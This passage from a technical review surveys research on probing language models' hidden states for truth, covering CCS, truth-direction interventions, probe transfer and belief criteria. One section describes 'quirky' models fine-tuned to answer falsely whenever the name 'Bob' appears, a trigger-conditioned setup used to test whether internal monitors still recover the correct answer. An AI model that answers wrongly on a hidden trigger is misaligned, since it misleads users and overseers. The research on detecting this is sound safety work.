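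Small models can show the same reversal with negation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found that a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on negated statements. A researcher who tried only the first direction might wrongly conclude that the decoder has no general representation of truth, when the problem was the choice of training statements.

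### Changing the model's answer

To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark added them to the states over the statement's last word and full stop. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. The model then labelled Spanish translations as true or false, even though most of the directions came from statements about cities or numbers.

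They measured the effect as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements. Let $PD$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$, with a superscript for true or false statements and an asterisk for the altered run:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{PD^-_*-PD^-}{PD^+-PD^-}$$

Suppose $PD$ is normally 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the value for false statements to 0.42. The effect is then $1.02/1.2=0.85$. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it labels true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives the reverse test.

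| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
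| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The difference in means has a far larger effect than the other methods on the 13-billion-parameter model, although all three classify the translations about equally well. On the larger model the effects are closer in size, and logistic regression sometimes has a slightly larger effect.

The fourth row is a problem because a direction that separates likely from unlikely text, and fails as a truth probe, still moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers most of the way from false to true. This test used only ordinary translations, and Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability almost coincide among them. So the interventions are good evidence that the model uses these states, but the evidence that the states represent truth rather than likelihood comes mainly from the negated statements. Neither test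 separates truth from what people commonly believe, because the statements are all uncontroversial.

### Decoders fine-tuned to answer wrongly

Latent knowledge matters most when a model's output is wrong, and the Llama-2 experiments don't cover that case. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such cases by fine-tuning eight decoders (six Pythia models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B) separately on each of twelve yes-or-no tasks. Each of the resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob".

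Bob's mistakes follow a rule in each task. In addition, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so Bob labels "23 + 41 = 74" as "True" and Alice labels it "False". When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob only checks for words like "not" and "never". Following such rules is more realistic than flipping the correct answers, because a model that flipped them could report the truth by reversing its output.

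Mallen and colleagues trained seven kinds of linear probe on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The correct answer and the model's answer are the same on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn either, but they can differ on Bob's. In cases where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the correct answer and 0 means it follows Bob's answer.

In the middle layers, probes usually matched the correct answer. In later layers they became less predictable and sometimes matched the model's output instead. This fits Burns and colleagues' explanation of UnifiedQA's results, in which the layer's position matters more than the model's architecture.

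The late layers still contained the correct answer, though. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's own prompts, it recovered the correct answer from the final layer with an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.867 on Alice's prompts. This counts against the idea that a decoder loses its abstractions on the way to the output. The correct answer and the output are both readable in the final layer, and training a probe on examples where they agree doesn't determine which one it learns.

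To avoid the late layers, they chose the earliest layer with at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on Alice's prompts. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.95, its advantage is 0.45, so they would choose the first layer to reach about 0.93. This method requires no labels from Bob's prompts.

They scored the probes by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance they recovered:

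$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained to predict correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. A harder test trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. In that test, the same method reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. The difference in means, without contrast pairs, recovered 69%, and CCS recovered 54%.

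CCS was also sensitive to variation in prompt wording. When the Mistral-7B prompts used a mixture of wordings instead of one, CCS's share of the gap fell from 67% to about zero, while the share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. A comparison of designs that relied on CCS alone could make a decoder look much less readable than it is.

These results are impressive for decoders, but the setup was favourable. Fine-tuning directly trained every model to compute the correct answer, because each had to produce it for Alice in the same format and on the same task. A model that learned a falsehood during pretraining might never compute the correct answer. The Bob models show that the truth can be readable inside a decoder that writes something else, but not how often this happens without such training.

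### Recurrent models

If the right state matters more than the design, the method should also work on models that aren't transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests this on Mamba and RWKV, which are recurrent models. They compress the text so far into a fixed-size state and update it as each token arrives, instead of attending to every earlier token. They still have layers and a hidden state for each token, so a probe can read them as it would a transformer's.

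The cleanest comparison is between Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, a transformer decoder. The two models are similar in size and were trained on the same text collection, SlimPajama, so data and scale are much less likely to explain any difference in results. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned each model on eleven of the Alice and Bob tasks, then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

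| Probe | Mamba 2.8b (AUROC) | BTLM-3b (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The recurrent model did slightly better with every probe. The main results list only 0.52 for BTLM-3b with contrast pairs, but its scores on the separate tasks average 0.71, so the lower figure looks like an error. Scores varied widely between tasks. With the difference-in-means probe, both models scored at least 0.97 on the sentiment of reviews and close to chance on squaring numbers.

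Two other methods were somewhat weaker on Mamba than on BTLM-3b. The first, an anomaly detector, learns what probe outputs across all layers look like on Alice's easy questions and flags prompts that deviate from them. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM-3b, depending on the probe. The second, steering, adds a direction to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba and 0.2 on BTLM-3b, and it had very little effect on either model for some behaviours, such as sycophancy. RWKV also responded less than Llama-2-7B to steering on some behaviours, though more consistently.

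Paulo and colleagues also trained a tuned lens on Mamba and RWKV. A tuned lens uses a linear map for each layer to convert the hidden state into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. Mamba's predictions in early layers were worse than the other models', mostly because it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so its first layers tend to return the input token.

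So attention isn't necessary for these methods to work. But Mamba and RWKV, like transformer decoders, read from left to right and predict the next token. The comparison changes how information travels between positions but keeps the reading direction and training objective the same, and these are what separate a decoder from an encoder. The Alice and Bob test also involved only Mamba, not RWKV.

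### Moving a probe from one model to another

In all of these studies, researchers train a new probe on each model and find that the same procedure works. A more demanding test is to apply a probe trained on one model to another without new labels.

Findings carry over easily between closely related models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied truth probes trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version. On city statements, these probes were 95.8% accurate, compared with 95.9% for probes trained on the tuned model.

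Unrelated models have hidden states of different lengths, and even where the lengths match, the same position in the vector need not mean the same thing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out the standard solution. Run both models on the same ordinary sentences and fit a linear map that predicts model A's states from model B's, $h_A\approx Mh_B+b$. Substituting this into A's probe gives a probe for B:

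$$w_A\cdot h_A\approx w_A\cdot(Mh_B+b)=(M^\top w_A)\cdot h_B+w_A\cdot b$$

The new probe's weights are $M^\top w_A$. The map is fitted without truth labels, so the probe can only work if the two models represent truth along directions that correspond in ordinary text.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, transferred probes between six left-to-right models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They mapped one model's states to another's using only a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, and fitted it on 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. On TruthfulQA, a difference-in-means probe from another model reached an AUROC of 0.82. Its advantage over chance was 86% of that of a probe trained on the model itself. A transferred logistic regression probe reached 0.80.

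More flexible maps matched the two models more closely on the ordinary sentences, but the probes they carried over did worse. Alpman and Altun attribute this to directions that vary little in ordinary text. A flexible map shrinks these directions because they contribute little to the fit, but a fifth of the TruthfulQA probe lies in them. A good match between two models on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee that the map preserves the part concerning truth.

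Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map by describing each prompt by the angles between its hidden states and those of 300 reference prompts. This gives 300 comparable numbers for every model, whatever its size. They trained probes to predict the correct option of a two-choice question just before the model answered. Moving a probe to another model barely changed its AUROC on science questions (from 99.4% to 99.2%) or on MMLU, a broad exam (from 96.2% to 95.9%), but lowered it from 89.1% to 72.5% on TruthfulQA.

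The size of that drop is a reason for caution about the other two figures. These probes could also predict almost perfectly which option the model was about to choose. When a model usually answers correctly, a probe for the correct option may only be detecting the answer the model is about to give. The correct option and the model's choice are more likely to differ on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, where transfer was also weakest.

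None of these studies transfers a probe between an encoder and a decoder, and there seems to be no published test that does so for truth. The closest is *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), which transferred whole hidden states instead. A small network learned to convert one model's state for a question into another's. A conversion succeeded if the converted state lay closest to the right question among twenty, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Conversions between pairs of decoders succeeded 45 to 50% of the time, while those from the decoder Qwen2-0.5B to the encoder half of FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned T5, succeeded 5% of the time.

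This is what we would expect if a model's design decided how it arranges information, but one failed map between two small models is weak evidence. FLAN-T5 differs from the decoders in its training as well as its attention, and with twenty questions, each success raises the score by five percentage points. The two similarity measures that Cárdenas Piepereit compared also disagree. One puts the decoders clearly closer to each other than to FLAN-T5, while the other, based on which items are nearest neighbours, gives overlapping ranges. Even a complete failure to map one space onto the other would not show that truth is harder to read in either. A better test would be to train a truth probe on one of Weller and colleagues' encoders and transfer it to the matching decoder, which has the same size and training data.

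## The view that probes do not read beliefs in any design

Sceptics doubt an assumption shared by the previous two views, that a probe which separates true statements from false ones has found something like the model's belief. A probe finds whatever separates its training examples, and properties other than truth might do so. If the probe has found one of those, it hardly matters whether the model is an encoder or a decoder.

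### Why the CCS loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't pick out truth on its own. Take any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Let $h(q)$ be 1 for questions that do and 0 for the rest. Now consider a probe that outputs $p^+=h(q)$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-=1-h(q)$ for the "No" text. Both losses are zero:

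$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\left[h(q)-\big(1-(1-h(q))\big)\right]^2=0,\qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{h(q),\,1-h(q)\}^2=0$$

The probe's answer to the question is the average of its two estimates:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(q)+\big(1-(1-h(q))\big)\right]=h(q)$$

A probe can have zero loss even if its output depends only on whether the question mentions an animal. There are $2^{100}$ ways to divide 100 questions into two groups, and for each one, some probe has zero loss.

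Such a probe's output has to flip between the two texts of a pair, although both mention the same animal. The probe therefore has to respond to the combination of animal and answer, with a high output for "animal" with "Yes" and for "no animal" with "No". Mean normalisation doesn't remove this combination.

The proof shows that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can compute only what the hidden states encode linearly, which rules out most of the $2^{100}$ divisions. The division CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the details of training. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their method works only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true, and that they did not know exactly when models do so.

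### Planted words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts to see what CCS finds in practice. They used Chinchilla-70B, a decoder, and the encoder halves of T5-11B and its instruction-tuned version, T5-FLAN-XXL. The tasks were to judge film reviews, answer yes-or-no questions about a passage and identify a text's topic. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points and compared it with two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the states vary most, and k-means sorts the states into two clusters.

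In the first experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Both texts of a contrast pair had the same word. On Chinchilla, PCA, k-means and CCS all classified film reviews well without the added words, but accuracy fell to 50% with them. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

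A more realistic prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and said that she thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only detect whether the word given as Alice's opinion matches the proposed answer, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents what she believes.

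The third experiment avoids that problem because the prompt never gives Alice's opinion of the text in question. The prompt has three worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, refuses to choose "Company" as a topic. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point. PCA and k-means still mostly gave the correct topic.

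| Model | States read from | Planted word | Stated opinion | Implied opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-70B | decoder, layer 30 of 80 | failed on reviews and passages, mixed on topics | failed after one mention | almost half of CCS probes failed |
| T5-11B | encoder half | failed on reviews and passages, at chance on topics | failed after one mention | unclear, as probes mostly detected whether a text was about a company |
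| T5-FLAN-XXL | encoder half | more resistant, but CCS sometimes failed | failed after several mentions | no clear failure |

The failure appears in both a decoder and the encoder half of an encoder-decoder, so bidirectional attention doesn't prevent it. Changing the layer didn't help either, since the probe still picked up Alice's opinion at every layer of Chinchilla tested. The most resistant model, T5-FLAN-XXL, has the same architecture as T5-11B but different fine-tuning, which suggests that training matters more here than design. No pure encoder, such as DeBERTa, was tested.

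The attempt to find truth without labels failed, but the correct answers probably remained in the hidden states. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, although its reported accuracy is on its own training data and is therefore weak evidence.

The choice of prompt can change the result even without a planted distraction. The unsupervised probes on Chinchilla did poorly on TruthfulQA with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers. A researcher who doesn't know the right answers has no principled way to choose between these prompts.

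Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have similar problems. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could check each one. Nobody has counted them, but Canavan and colleagues found that probes sorted political statements by leaning rather than accuracy, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

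### Random probes and orthogonal probes

Finding a direction that separates true from false is less impressive if many directions do so. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested whether many do in UnifiedQA's encoder and in GPT-J, using only datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets.

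The scoring rule accounts for part of this, because it lets researchers flip all of a CCS probe's answers if it scores below 50%. Suppose two random probes have accuracies of 30% and 70%. Their average is 50%, the same as guessing, but flipping the first probe's answers raises the average to 70%.

But flipping can't explain all of the 75% accuracy. On 400 test questions, a probe unrelated to truth would usually score within a few points of 50%, and flipping would raise its average only to about 52%. For random directions to reach 75%, they must often be correlated with truth, so truth must account for much of the variation in the hidden states. Burns made a similar point in the comments and added that going from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth. But Burns agreed that random probes are a better baseline than 50%, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

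Roger then trained a series of twenty CCS probes, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the series, especially on UnifiedQA, where removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs.

Burns replied that the twenty probes might all be sorting statements in the same way. Suppose every true statement has the state $(1,1)$ and every false one has $(-1,-1)$. A probe that reads only the first number classifies every statement correctly, and so does one that reads only the second. The two probes have directions at right angles but classify every statement the same way. Roger's own results fit this explanation. After Roger removed the single direction given by the difference in means, the accuracy of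 both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%.

Burns seems to be right about this. Twenty orthogonal probes are evidence of twenty different notions of truth only if they disagree on new kinds of statement, and Roger did not test that. A bigger problem for CCS is that its loss on new questions was sometimes worse than that of a constant output, because the probe often rated the "Yes" and "No" texts as both true or both false. The probe's accuracy was still high, so consistency can't be what makes CCS work. Burns cared more about accuracy than loss, but agreed that nobody knew whether the feature CCS finds corresponds to a model's beliefs.

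### Negation, and properties that coincide with truth

Labels rule out Banana and Shed, but Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued that supervised probes have a similar problem. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false. The statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. On LLaMA-30B, a decoder, the probes did well on topics they had not seen in training, and at the last layer they correctly classified 82.6% of the statements about scientific facts.

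Few of the statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann changed sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", probe accuracy on the facts fell to 40.8%. They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6%, and to 60.1% at the best of the three layers they tried.

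They also tried CCS, using each statement and its negation as a contrast pair. The loss was very low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. Mean normalisation should have hidden this difference, but the probes they report in detail were small neural networks rather than linear ones, and could use differences that remain after the averages match.

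These failures are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The layers tested were all among the last nine of sixty, where Mallen and colleagues later found probes less predictable, and Marks and Tegmark's probes handled negation after training on both affirmative and negated statements. But changes other than negation also cause trouble. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's performed poorly on statements written by a language model, even when they were trained on statements from the same source.

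Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual argument is harder to answer. Labelled data must consist of claims that people can confidently mark as true or false. Among such claims, truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, or being true and easy to verify online. Researchers can write statements that separate truth from some of these properties, but not from all of them. They also can't label claims when people don't know the answer, which is when a probe would be most useful.

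Consistency doesn't help. Let $x$ be a statement and $P(x)$ any property, such as being commonly believed. The laws of probability guarantee that

$$\Pr(x\wedge P(x))+\Pr(\neg x\vee\neg P(x))=1$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy this requirement as well as a probe for "true" can.

### What would count as a belief

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest according to them.

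Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions for calling a representation belief-like:

- Accuracy: what we read from it is mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it is roughly consistent across negations, combinations and rephrasings of a statement.
- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, so that one method of reading it works for all of them.
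- Use: it guides what the model does.

A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees. Accuracy is the easiest to show, but also the easiest to achieve by tracking the wrong property. Uniformity is harder to meet than it may seem, because a truth direction that reverses between subjects fails it. Llama-2-13B therefore falls short on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, while Llama-2-70B does better.

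Small recent models do worse. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction from wrong to right answers for each of three tests: ARC-Challenge (science questions), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, these directions were almost at right angles to each other. Unlike Roger's twenty probes, the directions came from different kinds of question, and one from the science questions didn't work on TruthfulQA. That looks more like several notions of a correct answer than one belief.

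Evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds has to come from interventions. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed the model's answers, but Tiwari and colleagues found that most of the features closest to a truth probe had little effect on answers. Both teams studied decoders, and Herrmann and Levinstein's examples also used decoders, so the claim that encoders hold clearer beliefs has not yet been tested this way.

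In both papers, Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They see this as an empirical question that existing probes have not answered. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict the next word can't track truth. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and people still track truth in many areas because it helps.

### Do hidden states contain more than the output?

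Another test of a probe is whether it reveals anything that the model's output doesn't. If it reveals nothing more, there is no latent knowledge for it to detect, whatever we call the representation.

The strongest evidence for such knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method $S$ ranks possible answers to a question $q$. With $\Omega$ as the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect one $\tilde a$, the score is the share of pairs in the right order:

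$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put three pairs in the right order, so $K_q=3/8$. Ranking them by its probability of replying "True" when asked whether each answer was true put five in the right order, and ranking them with a linear probe on the hidden states put all eight in the right order.

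They repeated this with the decoders Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The probe beat every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its relative advantage over the best output score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

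The practical gain was smaller. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions and the output scores were not.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) gave the output side the same advantage. They trained classifiers on the question, the answer, its length and format, the token probabilities, and how well repeated answers agreed, combined them into one baseline, and measured how much adding hidden states improved it. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to recall the identifiers of known cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. The other task was a set of multiple-choice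 questions about cybersecurity.

| Model and task | Output-side baseline (AUROC) | Hidden states alone (AUROC) | Both (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

Hidden states added almost nothing on the identifier task, but that result is weak evidence because a classifier given only the identifier scored 0.983 on Qwen. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, so the classifier could have learned from the labels which ones were false. This baseline measures what can be inferred from the text rather than from the model. The multiple-choice results are more informative. Hidden states alone did slightly better there than all the output-side information combined, and adding them to that information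 gave a modest but clear gain.

Some apparent latent knowledge is only the result of a badly placed cut-off between answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) studied models that answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether something was valid. The difference between a model's scores for the two words already ranked valid cases above invalid ones well (0.887 to 0.980). A probe improved this ranking by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised the smaller model's accuracy from 50% to 81% and the larger model's from 85% to 94%. Burns and colleagues' calibrated zero-shot baseline makes a similar correction.

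A wrong cut-off can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, though, because moving the cut-off doesn't change how answers rank. The studies may disagree partly because they compare different things. Knowing which questions are hard helps a lot in predicting which answers are wrong across many questions, and that information is available without hidden states. It doesn't help in ranking answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made both comparisons and found that, early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

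The baseline a probe is compared with matters just as much. Armstrong and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.693 for their direction against 0.578 for the answer's log probability, a single output signal. A later version of their paper is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. Hidden states added 7.4 points when predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper's explanation is that refusal depends on the model itself, whereas correctness depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether its answer is correct.

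Together, these results suggest that decoders hold some information about correctness that their outputs don't show, but usually less than a probe's accuracy alone would indicate. We can't tell from these results whether encoders hold more.

### Where the three views part

The sceptics' objections apply to every design, but a probe that passes tests with negations, planted opinions and strong output baselines is still worth comparing across models with different designs. The three views predict different results for that comparison.

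The two views differ over which tokens to read. If the design is decisive, an encoder may contain a clear verdict on a claim at positions where a decoder has none. If findings carry over, a decoder should do about as well as an encoder once the claim is complete. The choice of layer raises a similar issue, since the fragile results from GPT-J and UnifiedQA's decoder half could come from the design or from reading too close to the output.

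How a model looks up a fact also matters for the sceptics' condition of use. If encoders and decoders retrieve facts through different positions and components, a probe could work on both while reading states that play different roles in each.

Finally, differences that look like effects of attention may come from the training objective, fine-tuning or scale. T5-FLAN-XXL, for example, was less affected by distractions than T5-11B, although the two share an architecture.

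## Which tokens hold information about a statement

A decoder can't store whether a claim is true before the claim is complete, as the Chicago example showed, but an encoder could store this at any token, even one that comes before the evidence for or against the claim. Some of the clearest research on whether trained models store it this early uses small invented worlds in which researchers know the state of every object.

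### Encoder-decoders

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied two encoder-decoder models, T5 and BART. Each text in their first dataset, Alchemy, lists the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix the liquids. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction, froze them, and trained a linear probe on the encoder's output.

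The probe had to predict each beaker's contents after all the instructions, using only the encoder's states for the words that described that beaker at the start. The same encoder also processed each candidate claim, such as "the first beaker has 1 red". The probe scored a claim by comparing the encoder's average state over the claim with its average state over the beaker's description, and chose the claim with the highest score.

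The description of each beaker's starting contents comes before any of the instructions. A decoder's states for these words would be the same whatever happened to the beaker later, so a probe could only guess the later contents from the starting ones. On BART and T5, the probe got about 75% of beakers completely right, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. The encoder half had therefore added some information about later events to its states for earlier words.

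The gain is smaller against a stricter baseline, a probe on a model with random weights, which got 64.9%. The BART probe got every beaker right in only 7.6% of texts, and the T5 probe in 14.3%.

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each token position. Accuracy was highest at the words describing the beaker whose contents were being predicted, especially its colour. Probes on words describing other beakers were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common contents, which gives 32.4%.

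Their second dataset, TextWorld, consists of text adventure games, where information is much less local. The probe on T5 got 94.6% of objects right using an object's own mentions, and 93.2% using mentions of a different, randomly chosen object. Using the last mention of an object worked somewhat better than using the first (97.6% against 95.9%). So how tightly information clusters around the relevant words depends on the text, even within one model.

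Li and colleagues edited these states to find out whether the models use them. They wrote two texts with the same starting beakers, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. They ran both texts through the encoder, then replaced the first text's states for the tokens describing the second beaker with those from the other text. The decoder then wrote the next instruction from this mixture, which matched no real text.

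If the edit worked, the model should treat both beakers as empty and not try to pour from either. T5's instructions were consistent with this 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. BART's were consistent 57.7% of the time, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. This is good evidence that the decoder uses what the encoder stores at those words. It also partly answers a doubt raised in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), where tests of models' predictions suggested that the models either don't capture the state of the world or don't use it.

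However, representing what a beaker in a story contains is not quite the same as judging whether a claim is true. Li and colleagues supplied the claims themselves, and the models never had to judge one. A proposition may also have no single location. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a later method by Feng and colleagues that detects names and countries with separate probes, then uses a "binding probe" to match each name to a country. If a model stores facts this way, searching for one token that holds the whole proposition will fail.

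### Decoders when the evidence comes last

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much the causal mask lowers accuracy when evidence comes after the claims it bears on. They gave 21 decoders from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families four reading tests, in which each question has a passage and four options. The models averaged 69.26% accuracy with the passage first and 54.54% with the passage last, a gap of 14.72 points. With the passage last, they did about as well as with no passage.

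The reason is easy to state formally. Let $C$ be the passage, $Q$ the question, $O$ the options, and $h_O$ the hidden states over the options. If the passage comes last, then

$$h_O=f(Q,O),\qquad I(h_O;C\mid Q,O)=0$$

The second equation means that, given the question and options, the option states contain no information about the passage. When the passage comes first, $h_O=f(C,Q,O)$, so the state over option B can reflect whether the passage supports B.

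The mask doesn't prevent a correct answer, because the position that predicts the answer can attend to everything. The passage tokens come after the options and can attend to them, so the state over a sentence in the passage could reflect which option that sentence supports. Ok and Lee therefore go a little too far when they argue that the model has to compare the passage with the options in a single step at the end. A probe might find this information in the passage states, although the models evidently make poor use of it.

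Two other explanations fit the results less well. Base and instruction-tuned models had almost the same gap (14.70 and 14.12 points), and five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. If the models were unfamiliar with prompts that put the passage last, instruction tuning or worked examples should have changed the gap substantially. Forgetting the options does not explain the gap either, since the models could repeat them 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

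Ok and Lee then intervened in three ways:

- They put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage.
- They put the passage last but patched in option states from a run with the passage first, in the middle and later layers.
- They put the passage last and repeated the options after it.

Their averages hide large differences between model families. The table gives the mean change in accuracy for each family, calculated from individual model results and rounded to whole points.

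| Family | Passage last instead of first | Blocking attention | Patching option states | Repeating the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (6 models) | −13 | −13 | −1 | +8 |
| Qwen (11 models) | −16 | −40 | +9 | +7 |
| Gemma (4 models) | −14 | −11 | +7 | +11 |
| All 21 | −15 | −27 | +6 | +8 |

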